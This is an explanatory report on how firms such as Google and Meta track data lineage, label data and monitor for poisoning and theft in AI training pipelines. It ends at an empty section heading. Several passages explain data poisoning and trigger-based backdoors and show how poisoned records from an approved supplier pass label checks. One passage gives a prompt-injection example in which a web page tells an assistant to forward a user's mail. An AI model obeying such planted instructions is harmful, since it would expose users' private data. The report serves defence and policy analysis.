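# How large technology firms track data and monitor it for corruption and theft to secure AI systems, and how well this works

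## What data tracking and monitoring are meant to protect

Data tracking means recording where data came from and where it went. Data monitoring means checking data, and the activity around it, for signs that something is wrong. Large technology firms do both on a very large scale, partly to secure their AI systems, which depend on data more directly than ordinary software does. An engineer can read a conventional program to find out what it will do, but a trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer has adjusted until the model predicts its training examples well. Someone who can change the examples can therefore change the model's behaviour without editing any code.

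AI systems also handle data that people would like to steal. Chat assistants read users' mail and files, and the firms that run them may hold years of messages, photographs and search histories.

Firms built many of their tracking systems to comply with privacy rules, which require them to show that they use personal data only for permitted purposes. A data map made for a privacy regulator records what programs do when they work as intended. It may not help against someone who lies about where data came from or copies data to sell it.

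### One document's path into a model

Suppose a hardware shop publishes a web page on how to wire a light switch. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, copies the page for an AI developer. The developer should store the copy with a record of its *data provenance*: where the page came from, who supplied it and on what terms. Such records are *metadata*, labels that describe a piece of data's source, type, owner and permitted uses.

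The page can carry false instructions before the crawler reaches it, if someone breaks into the shop's site or runs the site dishonestly. *Data poisoning* means putting altered or false examples into training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Anyone at the developer is unlikely to read the page and notice, because training datasets are so large. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where language models' data comes from, gives the example of FineWeb, a collection of web text that runs to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 44 terabytes. Some datasets contain only web addresses, so the content a developer downloads can differ from what the person who compiled the list saw.

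Cleaning programs then strip out menus and advertisements, discard near-copies and drop text that looks worthless. Even without an attacker, a faulty program might delete the word "not" from the shop's instructions at this stage, or a failing processor might garble a few characters. *Data corruption* is any unwanted change to data, whether an attacker, a software bug or faulty hardware caused it. *Data lineage* is the record of how data moved and changed on its way from source to dataset, model or product. Firms often keep it as a *lineage graph*, a map whose points are data stores, jobs (programs that process data) and models, and whose links show data passing between them.

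The developer then stores the cleaned page in a file with many others. An intruder, or an employee with access, could edit the file, copy it, or use it for a purpose that its terms exclude. To detect edits, the developer can compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, then recompute it before training and check that the two match. An *attestation*, a signed statement of how, where and from what source someone built a file, provides more information. Neither shows whether the content is true, so the hash will still match even if the shop's page was false when the crawler copied it.

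To prevent misuse, a developer can use *information flow control*, which attaches labels that stay with data as it moves and blocks the data from going anywhere its labels don't allow. For example, a label might allow a shop's web page into a search index but not into a training set.

During training, the computer adjusts the model's weights in response to the page and everything else in the dataset. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that the weights hold no link back to the sources. They also found no general method for erasing a piece of data from a trained language model. A developer who learns after training that the page was poisoned can use lineage to list the models that trained on it, but the dependable fix is to retrain those models without it.

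The damage may also be hard to see. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger. In experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to create a backdoor.

Once the model is in use, its weights and its answers are both worth stealing. A rival can collect the answers in bulk to train its own model. The shop's page can also do harm at this stage, even if it was never in the training data, through *prompt injection*. This is text placed in material an AI system reads, which the system then follows as an instruction. For example, if the page includes an instruction to forward the user's mail, an assistant that opens the page for a user may do it.

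### Four measures and the threats they answer

Firms protect this path with four broad kinds of measure. One is tracking origin and lineage, which helps keep out bad or forbidden material. It lets a firm refuse sources it distrusts and, when a source turns out to be bad, find every dataset and model derived from it. It helps least when the source looks respectable, because the lineage graph will correctly trace the poisoned page to the hardware shop without revealing that the page was poisoned. Research on provenance does not always deal with attackers. Hohensinner and colleagues reviewed 95 publications but left out data security because they thought it deserved its own survey.

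Firms monitor how data is used inside and outside the company to detect misuse by people and programs that already have access. An engineer who looks up a former partner's messages, for example, has a valid password but no legitimate reason to read them. Contractors, app developers and suppliers may likewise receive data under an agreement and then use it for purposes the agreement doesn't allow.

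Corruption and poisoning call for *anomaly detection*, which flags data or behaviour that departs from the norm. It needs no list of known attacks, but it does need a good description of what is normal. Poison that resembles ordinary text is hard for it to detect, and a new product or a public holiday can trigger false alarms.

The remaining measure is detecting attempts to take user data. *Scraping* is automated bulk collection of data through a service's ordinary pages or interfaces. AI developers gather much of their training text in a similar way, and others can scrape the developers' services. Intruders may instead use stolen passwords, or prompt injection that makes the firm's assistant release the data. A single request in such a campaign often looks legitimate, so detection has to be based on the volume, timing and sequence of requests.

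Conventional computer security already provides part of this protection. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, written for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Sherman (2025) divided the data behind AI into seven components, including training data, testing data, model weights and the interfaces through which other software reaches a model. Sherman found that access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption already address many of the risks to these components, with poisoning and backdoors the clearest exceptions. Encryption stops outsiders from reading stored files, but it does not stop a developer from collecting a poisoned document. Sherman recommended filtering training data for poisoning and testing the model's behaviour and design for backdoors, though research on both was still emerging.

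### Why most alarms can be false

Engineers judge a detector by three measurements. *Recall* is the share of bad items that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad. Because bad items are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false alarms even when it has high recall and a low false positive rate.

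If a database receives 1,000,000 accesses, of which 10 are malicious, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate finds 9 of the malicious ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are actually malicious, is 9 divided by 10,009, or about 0.09%. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

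In general, if *p* is the share of all items that are bad, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

precision = (*R* × *p*) / (*R* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that found all 10 malicious accesses, with the same false positive rate, would have a precision of 0.10%. Cutting the false positive rate improves precision far more, as the table shows for the same database at 90% recall.

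| False positive rate | False alarms | Malicious accesses found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |

In practice a stricter detector usually misses more attacks as well, so the lower rows are harder to reach than they look.

The formula also explains why laboratory results can mislead. If a tester runs the original detector on a sample in which half the accesses are malicious, its precision is about 99%, compared with 0.09% on the live database.

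Recall is also hard to measure because a firm has no list of the attacks it missed, whereas it can investigate its alarms to learn which were false. Testers can estimate recall by planting bad items and counting how many the detector finds, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack they thought to plant.

How much precision a firm needs depends on what it does after an alarm. A filter on training data can be wrong often, because removing one harmless page from a collection of trillions of words makes almost no difference. Alarms that lead a firm to lock a customer out of an account or accuse an employee need to be right more often, because a mistake can harm that person.

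### Official advice and the law

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives advice on these problems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published it in May 2025 jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security authorities of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, though some of the advice is for those who compile datasets and build large models.

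The agencies describe three risks. The first is the data supply chain, since data or models from a third party may already contain false or malicious material, and someone may tamper with data after it arrives. The second is maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning. Under this heading the agencies also discuss missing metadata, statistical bias and unintended duplicates. The third is data drift, in which the inputs to a working system gradually change until they no longer resemble the data it learned from. One of the agencies' examples is a feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

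Their main recommendations follow the path of the document fairly closely:

- Buy or collect data from reliable sources, and log its origin and movements in a signed ledger that allows additions but no silent changes.
- Use hashes to detect tampering, and have each person who revises a dataset sign the revision.
- Classify data by sensitivity, restrict access to it and encrypt it.
- Run anomaly detection before training, and remove suspicious items.
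- Check the training database's certificate before each training run, and abort the run if the check fails.
- Ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised.

The agencies are cautious about data crawled from the open web because no trusted curator has reviewed it and there is no original version to compare a hash against. They suggest, for instance, trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites at once. They think organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data should not use it until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

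Some of the agencies' advice is questionable. They suggest treating slow change as probable drift and abrupt change as a probable attempt to compromise the model. That rule would miss a well-made backdoor, which doesn't affect measured performance until the trigger appears. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided those examples are few.

The agencies report no tests of their recommendations. Most of the 34 works they cite are standards and other official documents. The exceptions include a study showing that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical, and experiments on detecting drift in medical images. Neither measures what share of attacks the combined recommendations would stop. The agencies concede that filtering bad material out of web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" for which they cannot yet prescribe precise methods. They would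 like model providers to supply evidence, such as test results, that the providers' filters work.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes protection against data poisoning a legal requirement. High-risk AI systems must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data or tamper with any pre-trained components they use. The article does not specify a method or a detection rate.

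The legal category of high-risk AI includes stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary. It also includes AI in some products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

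The Act does not class a general-purpose language model as a high-risk system in itself. The poisoning clause of Article 15 applies when somebody uses such a model to build a high-risk product, such as a tool for screening job applicants. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. Article 55 adds requirements for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines these separately from the rules on high-risk systems.

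### What outsiders can check

Anyone who wants to verify a firm's account of its data needs to know what the data is, and most large developers disclose little about it. The best comparative measure is an annual index compiled mainly by researchers at American universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models that serve as the base for many products, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41 out of 100. The 2024 average was 58, but 55 of the indicators are new and others are stricter, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

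Training data was among the least transparent areas. Twelve indicators cover how a firm acquires data, including its five largest public datasets, its licensed sources and its use of customers' data. The average score on these was 31%. Five more cover the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it from the description. The average score on those was 15%, and eight of the 13 firms scored zero.

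| Firm and model | Acquisition of data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 firms | 31% | 15% |

Microsoft declined to take part. IBM received full marks, which suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, although Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose their sources. The scores measure only what firms publish, so a firm could keep an excellent lineage graph for its own engineers and still score zero. An outsider could not tell that firm from one with no graph.

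Firms were more open about theft. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed what they do to prevent unauthorised copying of their models' weights. Both companies had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

Downloadable models do not get round the problem, because their weights come without the training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, applied 24 of the index's indicators to 41 releases of downloadable models, with a cutoff in August 2026. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. For example, the report on Meta's original Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion drawn from each, but the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 offered no equivalent. None of the 41 releases met the requirement for outside access to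 the data.

A minority of developers do publish their training code and extensive information about their data. In Islam and Zaman's sample, all 14 such releases described the data well enough for an outsider to reproduce it, while none of the 27 that offered little beyond weights did. The better-known releases tend to be in the larger group. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

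## Google's checks on data before training

Google scored zero on the transparency index's questions about the properties of its training data, but it has published a fairly detailed account of how it decides what its models may train on. *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data* (Novak, Deutscher and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels, logs and automatic checks that Google's engineers use. The paper is part of the Secure AI Framework, Google's public guidance on securing AI systems. Much of the paper is general advice to other organisations, and the rest covers Google's own systems. Google's *Latest Insights*, a list of security publications with entries up to December 2026, includes no newer paper on training data.

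Throughout, Novak and colleagues aim for Google to train models only on data that its own rules, its agreements with customers and partners, and the law allow. They never mention poisoning. Some of the checks could still hinder an attacker, but which ones depends on how the checks work.

### Recording what happens to data

Engineers at Google have been mapping the company's data for at least a decade. *Goods* (Halevy, Olston and colleagues, 2016) describes a catalogue of internal datasets with more than 26 billion entries. To work out which datasets came from which, the researchers analysed logs of what each job had read and written. There were too many events to process them all, so they used a sample and stored only the links within a few steps of each dataset. An engineer could use this partial record to help find the source of a bug, but not to prove that a forbidden dataset never reached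 a particular model.

The newer system relies on two kinds of sensor. *Event sensors* are pieces of code in Google's storage and processing systems that send a record to a central log whenever a job reads, writes or deletes data. Each record holds the action, the identifiers of the job and the data store, and some privacy and security metadata. For example, a record might show that job 48213 read store 907, and another system must translate those numbers before a reader can tell what they refer to.

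*Semantic sensors* record what the processing was for. The developer of a data-processing program adds a call to a logging library, and the program then writes an entry such as "anonymization was run on dataset 123". Combined with the record from event sensors, this entry can show that job 48213 anonymised data while reading from one store and writing to another. Event sensors require no work from the developer once they are in place, but the reliability of a semantic record depends on the person who wrote the call.

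Automatic records alone tend to produce a lineage graph with too many links, mainly because many teams share the same systems. Suppose one shared job reads a dataset from each of 50 teams and writes a separate output for each. The log shows only the 50 inputs and 50 outputs, so any input might have reached any output. To be safe, the graph must include all 2,500 possible links, although only 50 are real. If one team's dataset is forbidden for training, all 50 outputs look forbidden too. Novak and colleagues' remedy is to have people declare which inputs went into which outputs, and to add those declarations to the automatic record.

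The graph can also lose links. If someone copies a model in a way that separates it from its history, staff have to attach the records to the copy by hand.

### Labels on datasets, rows and fields

Google's software needs labels as well as the graph to decide whether data may go somewhere. An engineer who sets up a database can declare what type of data a field holds, where it came from and how long Google may keep it. When engineers submit new code, a machine-learning tool suggests labels for them to review.

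People understand why a team collected a piece of data, which programs often can't determine, but people also make mistakes. Novak and colleagues describe someone who labels street addresses as "coarse" location data, or mistypes "ZIP+4" as "ZIP4". Either error could make a check apply the wrong rule.

Labels can apply to a whole dataset, to a row (one record in it) or to a field (one item within a record, such as an address).

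| Level | What it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | One quick check accepts or rejects everything | A single restricted record can restrict the whole file |
| Row | A job can keep permitted records and drop the others | Labelling takes longer, labels take up more storage, and every record needs its own check |
| Field | A tool can hide or remove one item and keep the rest of the record | Labels are the most detailed, and must stay consistent with those at other levels |

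If a file has only a dataset label and one of its records contains a location, Google would have to treat the entire file as location data.

Novak and colleagues favour labelling whole datasets in pretraining and individual rows in fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of material. Relatively few researchers work on it, and they use a small number of very large datasets, so dataset labels are practical and add little overhead. Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained model with a smaller set of chosen examples. More researchers do this, and they often mix records from many sources or pick them by hand. Row labels keep each record's rules attached to it in the mixture, provided that every tool along the way preserves the labels.

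Dataset labels make sense for compliance if everything in a dataset was obtained on the same terms, but they are a weak defence against poisoning. If a developer gave a whole web crawl one label, the hardware shop's false wiring instructions would share it with billions of other pages.

Labels also have to change at the right times. A copy of user data should keep its "user data" label, but an anonymisation job should remove that label from its output. The job is therefore worth protecting, since an intruder who controlled it could remove the label from data that still contained names. Users can also change their consent, so Novak and colleagues suggest that it may be better to store a user's identifier and look up the user's current choice when a job runs than to rely on a label from months earlier.

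### Three checks on a training job

Google enforces its rules with *policy engines*, programs that compare a proposed use of data with written policies. An engine receives the proposed action, the data's labels and the context, and checks them against a set of constraints, often hundreds or more.

The earliest check happens when an engineer configures a job, before it processes any data. The training system must declare all its inputs and outputs. The engine then checks whether the job complies, based on the planned processing and the labels on every dataset involved. Training a large model is expensive, so a firm wants to find problems before training starts. It also wants to know how much data the rules will remove, because too little may remain to make training worthwhile.

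While the job runs, a filter compares each record's labels, such as the purpose for which Google collected it, with the policy for this use, and drops records that don't comply. The filter lets the job use the permitted part of a mixed dataset, whereas the configuration check can reject the whole job.

Finally, a lineage review checks what has already been done to the data. Some data is acceptable only after a particular step, such as a reviewer's approval or the removal of personal details. (Google's tool for removing them, Cloud DLP, can detect more than 190 types of information.) Before a model trains on the dataset, the review confirms that this step took place. Novak and colleagues describe lineage as a way to verify the other controls, since by itself it only shows what was done. They also propose using a finished model's lineage to decide whether a product may use the model.

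### When a label is missing

A policy engine must either allow the use of data that has no label (*fail open*) or block it (*fail closed*). Novak and colleagues recommend choosing separately for each kind of label. A firm might safely assume a default value for some missing labels, but the job should stop if a label needed for legal compliance is missing. They don't disclose which labels fail open at Google.

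Failing closed is better for security, because if a check fails open, someone can get forbidden data past it just by leaving the label off.

But a developer that fails closed, refusing all data with incomplete records, would lose a lot of useful text, because missing labels are common. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a 2025 proposal for proving what data a model trained on, cites an audit in which the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. Staff under pressure to finish a model might also fill in labels carelessly, and a wrong label is worse than a missing one because the check will accept it. The NSA and its partner agencies also warn that an AI system is at risk if an attacker modifies its metadata.

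### A worked example

Suppose a firm wants to fine-tune a customer-service assistant on a file of 100,000 records. Most are real conversations with customers, and a contractor wrote the rest. The firm's policy allows training on a customer's conversation only if the customer agreed and the firm has removed all names. The file contains:

- 70,000 conversations with customers who agreed
- 20,000 conversations with customers who refused
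- 6,000 conversations with no consent label
- 4,000 records from the contractor, with a label permitting training. A dishonest employee of the contractor has poisoned 200 of them.

When the engineer configures the job, the policy engine finds a dataset label showing that the file contains mixed consent. If the job has no row filter, the engine blocks it, and the firm can't use any of the 100,000 records. Once the engineer adds a filter, the job passes. The filter hasn't removed any records yet, but the firm can count the labels to see how many it will remove.

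The filter then drops the 20,000 conversations with customers who refused. If it fails closed, it also drops the 6,000 unlabelled ones, which leaves 74,000 records. If it fails open, 80,000 remain, and the firm doesn't know whether it has permission to use 6,000 of them.

Before training, the lineage review checks that the remaining customer conversations went through the job that removes names. They did, so the dataset passes. If the engineer had used a copy made before that job ran, the review would have rejected it even though every remaining record had a valid consent label.

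| Records | At the start | After configuration check | After filter, failing closed | After lineage review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer agreed | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Customer refused | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| No consent label | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Contractor, sound | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Contractor, poisoned | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 74,000 | 74,000 |

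All 200 poisoned records pass the filter because they came from an approved supplier with the right label and nobody examined their contents. Their share of the dataset rises from 0.20% to 0.27% because the filter removed only harmless records.

### How much evidence there is

Nobody outside Google has published a test of these checks. Novak and colleagues give no figures for how well the checks work, what share of training jobs goes through the policy engines, how many labels are wrong, or how often the checks block something they should allow. Google could measure some of this by planting forbidden records.

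Coverage matters most, because a job that bypasses the policy engines skips both the configuration check and the filter. Coverage does not seem to be automatic, since Novak and colleagues suggest turning guidelines into formal requirements once most major systems enforce them, partly to discourage teams from using custom systems without the built-in protections.

A Google policy filter removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out of AI training, according to a Google document from August 2024. A Justice Department lawyer produced the document in a US competition case, and Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, confirmed the figure in his testimony. Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, a Bloomberg report from May 2025, covers his evidence.

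He also confirmed that Google's search division could train on the same material for use in search, because the opt-out covered only Google DeepMind's work. Whether a page was filtered out therefore depended on who wanted the data and why, which is normal for a policy check, although a poisoned page would be equally harmful in either division. The testimony doesn't show whether the filter was part of the system that Novak and colleagues describe, or how many opted-out pages it missed.

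### Which attacks the checks would stop

The checks could stop an attack that depends on an unapproved or unlabelled source. If an intruder adds a new file to a training job, the file should have no approval or recorded history, so a configuration check that rejects data it cannot verify would block it. The check would also stop a researcher from training on an unvetted dataset downloaded from the internet. Some poisoned data arrives in these ways, and a firm can keep it out without having to detect that it is poisoned.

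False labels are harder to deal with. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that standard security procedures don't cover insiders, or attackers who use a trusted developer's name to alter a dataset in a public repository. An attacker might also change a file's contents and leave its label alone. At Microsoft, Stokes, England and Kane proposed a defence in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021). The creator of a dataset signs a record containing the dataset's metadata and hashes of its contents, so later changes to either can be detected. Novak and colleagues do not describe signing labels in this way.

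Poisoned content from an approved source would get through, as it did in the worked example. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats in the Secure AI Framework, describes an attacker who pollutes a public source that a developer later collects, and a malicious insider who submits poisoned examples for fine-tuning. In both cases, the poisoned data can arrive through normal channels with accurate labels. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a research survey, found no fully effective solution to poisoning, and warned that limiting collection to trusted sources works only if those sources are reliable.

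Google's own guidance mostly treats permission and poisoning as separate problems. Google's *Controls*, which matches safeguards to risks, lists ensuring that training data is authorised as a safeguard against "Unauthorized Training Data" but not against "Data Poisoning". For poisoning, it recommends detecting and removing bad data, keeping inventories, limiting access, protecting integrity and using secure tools. The division is less clear in Curry and Beanish (2025), *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, which cites Novak and colleagues' paper under the safeguard for removing poisoned data. The filtering described under that safeguard targets "harmful, biased, toxic, and sensitive information", but carefully made poisoned data may not resemble any of these. Google's statistical checks on data are a separate defence.

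If the firm in the example later discovered the poison, it could use the lineage graph to find the affected models. But false links in the graph would lead it to retrain models that were never exposed, and a missing link could leave a poisoned model in use.

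## Meta's map of where user data goes

Google's policy checks work only if the company knows what data it holds and where the data has been. In 2021, privacy engineers at Facebook (now Meta) admitted in an internal memo that their company did not know this well enough. Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site, published extracts in 2022.

The engineers worked on advertising, the core of the company's business. They wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how the company could get the ink back into the bottle. They concluded that Facebook couldn't confidently promise not to use a given kind of data for a given purpose.

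European law expects companies to be able to make that promise. Under its principle of *purpose limitation*, a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. Facebook had already been caught using phone numbers for advertising and friend suggestions after users supplied them to secure their accounts.

A Facebook spokesperson told Motherboard that the memo left out the company's "extensive processes and controls" and so did not show that Facebook was breaking the law. Two employees whom the company put forward said that it did not yet have technical control over every piece of data, but that it did have some controls, such as a flag that stays with data when a user opts out of its use in advertising. The memo argued for an overhaul, which was a reason to dwell on the problems, but the two employees' statements support its main point.

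Meta has since described the overhaul in a series of engineering posts. It calls the result Privacy Aware Infrastructure, a set of tools that identify data, trace where it goes, block forbidden uses and produce evidence of compliance. In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta said it had assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its infrastructure.

### Labels come first

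Before a lineage graph can show where data about religion goes, someone has to identify which fields contain it. Meta (2025) reported that it had more than 100 million *schemas*, or descriptions of the fields in a dataset, across more than 100 data systems. The schema for a Facebook Dating profile, for example, lists the user's name, age and religious views, and a label marks the last field as information about faith. Software samples the data and suggests labels, which developers confirm or correct. The software can also assign a label by itself when its confidence is high enough.

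Names and formats are often ambiguous. A long number might be a time or a user's identifier. A field called "age" might hold a person's age or the number of seconds a computer should keep a temporary file. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes how the company now handles such cases. Fixed rules settle about 85% of them, and a language model classifies the other 15%, using roughly 400 times as much computing. The model's input includes the code that uses the field and the field's lineage. Engineers remove any existing privacy label from this input because the model could otherwise copy it.

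Meta also reports that one classifier labelled almost everything as non-sensitive and still had high overall accuracy, although its recall on a rare sensitive category was low. High accuracy can hide low recall when sensitive data is rare. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 fields hold religion data, a program that never applies the religion label is 99.9% accurate but has a recall of zero. In another case, a broad new rule let the software classify more fields automatically but made it miss more of a sensitive category. Engineers caught the problem in a trial run, before the rule affected live decisions.

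These errors carry over into every later stage. If the software labels someone's religion as ordinary system data, nothing prompts Meta's other tools to trace or protect it.

### How Meta builds the graph

In January 2025 Meta explained how it traces data, using the example of religion on Facebook Dating. Users can state their religion so that the app can match them with people who share it, and Meta promises not to use the answer to personalise its other products. The user's phone sends the answer to a web server, which stores it in a database and writes it to a log. Meta's tools have to find both flows.

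One method is *static analysis*, in which a program reads the source code and works out where data could go if the code ran. It can cover code that rarely runs, but it also reports flows that never happen, because it can't determine which parts of the code are in use.

Meta therefore combines it with Privacy Probes, a tool that watches real requests. Engineers have added the probes to the shared software through which data enters a program (a *source*) and leaves it (a *sink*). For a sample of requests, a probe holds the incoming and outgoing values in memory and compares them. If a value that came in also appears in what went out, the probe records a likely flow, along with the time and the part of the program responsible. Meta gives three examples:

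| Value received | Value logged | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | Exact match | High |
| "Buddhist" | A longer record containing "Buddhist" | Partial match | High |
| "Catholic" and "Christian" | A count of 2 | No match | Low |

In the third case, the server counted the religions and logged only the number. The log entry depends on the user's answer, but the two values share no text, so matching misses the connection. The probe would also find no match if a program encrypted the word "Atheist" or replaced it with a code number, even though someone could recover the original.

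The probe also keeps a fuller list of every source and sink that appeared in the same request, including unmatched cases, and people review it for transformed data. Like Google's automatic records of shared jobs, this list contains many false links.

Sampling is another limit, and it matters more for theft than for privacy compliance. Meta does not give its sampling rate, but suppose a probe examines one request in 1,000. An ordinary feature that handles a million requests a day would appear in the sample about 1,000 times. Someone who copied data in only 10 requests would have about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

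Much of the data then moves to Meta's *data warehouse*, a very large store used for analysis and AI training. Engineers usually process data there with SQL, a standard language for querying databases. An SQL query names the tables it reads and the table it writes, so Meta logs the queries and uses a program to extract the links. In Meta's example, a query copies the "religion" column of one table into a "target_religion" column in another, and the graph records the link between them. Some jobs don't use SQL throughout, and their logs may show a read or a write but not both. Meta tries to match the reads with the writes using details such as the job's identifier.

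The last step is to trace data from tables to models. A training job has a configuration file that lists its inputs, and Meta parses this file to link the inputs to the resulting model. For Facebook Dating, the file lists a training table, a score computed from users' religion, and the model that ranks possible matches. Meta also records data flows during training, in the software that loads data and trains the model.

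The full graph is too large for a developer to read, so Meta built a tool that extracts the part about religion. It starts from the fields where religion data enters and follows the high-confidence links. When it reaches a doubtful link, a developer or an automatic rule decides whether religion data passes through, and the search continues from the points they keep. Rejecting a point also removes everything downstream of it. This saves a lot of work when the decision is right, but a wrong rejection could hide a whole branch of the graph.

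### Why Meta added Policy Zones

Meta used to enforce purpose limits with what it calls *point checks*. These are conditions in the code, or lists of who may open a dataset, that apply at a single point. They fail when data takes a route that has no check.

Facebook had a failure of this kind that lasted about two years. In April 2018 it promised to stop giving an app new non-public information about users who had not opened the app for 90 days. But one type of request, for data about a friend of the app's user, bypassed the check, according to the *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, a document from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An engineer noticed the mistake in June 2020.

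Lineage can show such routes, but Meta wrote in August 2024 that point checks and lineage together were not enough. Lineage detected a transfer only after it had happened, and people still had to audit large numbers of datasets and pieces of code. Access lists also required Meta to store data for different purposes separately, which was expensive because the same programs often process all of it.

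Meta's answer was Policy Zones, its version of information flow control. Policy Zones checks data while a program is running and can block a data flow before it is complete. A later section describes how researchers apply information flow control inside AI assistants.

In July 2025 Meta explained the system using records about messages, such as delivery times. The software that logs these records attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA, and a central file lists the purposes for which the company may use data with that label. Anything made from the records must be under restrictions at least as strict. If *L* stands for the set of labels on a dataset, the basic rule for a job with *n* inputs is

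*L*(output) ⊇ *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *n*)

A job's output must carry every label that any of its inputs carried, and the job's purpose must be one that all of those labels allow. Suppose the label on messaging records allows only spam detection, and the label on Dating profiles allows only matchmaking. A spam filter could use the messaging records if its output kept their label. Policy Zones would reject any job that combined the two datasets, because no purpose satisfies both labels.

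For an SQL query, the check works as follows:

1. A program parses the query to find its inputs, its outputs and what it does to the data.
2. A policy service compares the labels and the purpose with the rules.
3. If the flow is allowed, the policy service issues a cryptographically signed token.
4. The service that controls access to the warehouse checks the token before it releases the data.

Before this change, the access service checked each request in isolation. For example, it would check a person's request to read table A separately from their request to write to table B, so it couldn't detect that they were copying A into B. The signature also makes it harder for a program to fake passing the check.

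Enforcing a new rule immediately would break many existing programs, so Policy Zones begins in *logging mode*, where it reports forbidden flows without stopping them. Meta illustrates this with an invented rule that "banana data" may go into smoothies but not banana bread. A program loads banana data and writes it to two logs, and Policy Zones reports both. An engineer labels one log as banana data, because its use is permitted, deletes the code that writes to the other, and then switches to *enforcement mode*. If another developer later adds code that writes banana data to an unlabelled log, Policy Zones blocks the write.

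An engineer can also *reclassify* a flow, which means declaring that the restricted information does not reach the output. Some form of this is necessary because of *label creep*, in which outputs inherit the labels of all the data a program touches, even when they contain none of the restricted information. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) listed label creep and reclassification among the main difficulties in designing the system.

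Reclassification is an obvious target for an attacker, like the anonymisation jobs that remove labels at Google. Meta limits who can create, attach or remove a label, and allows reclassification only under rules specific to that label. These rules may require an expert's review or a technique that adds statistical noise to hide individuals' data.

Policy Zones has gaps in its coverage. In 2024 some systems still relied on point checks because Meta had not connected them to Policy Zones. In July 2025 Meta said it still had trouble with "opaque operators", steps written in a general-purpose programming language that its SQL parser cannot analyse. For some of these it had gone back to storing and processing the data separately. Meta also runs separate versions of Policy Zones for the warehouse and its web servers, with a process to ensure that the rules in one "eventually" appear in the other.

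### AI glasses and generative AI

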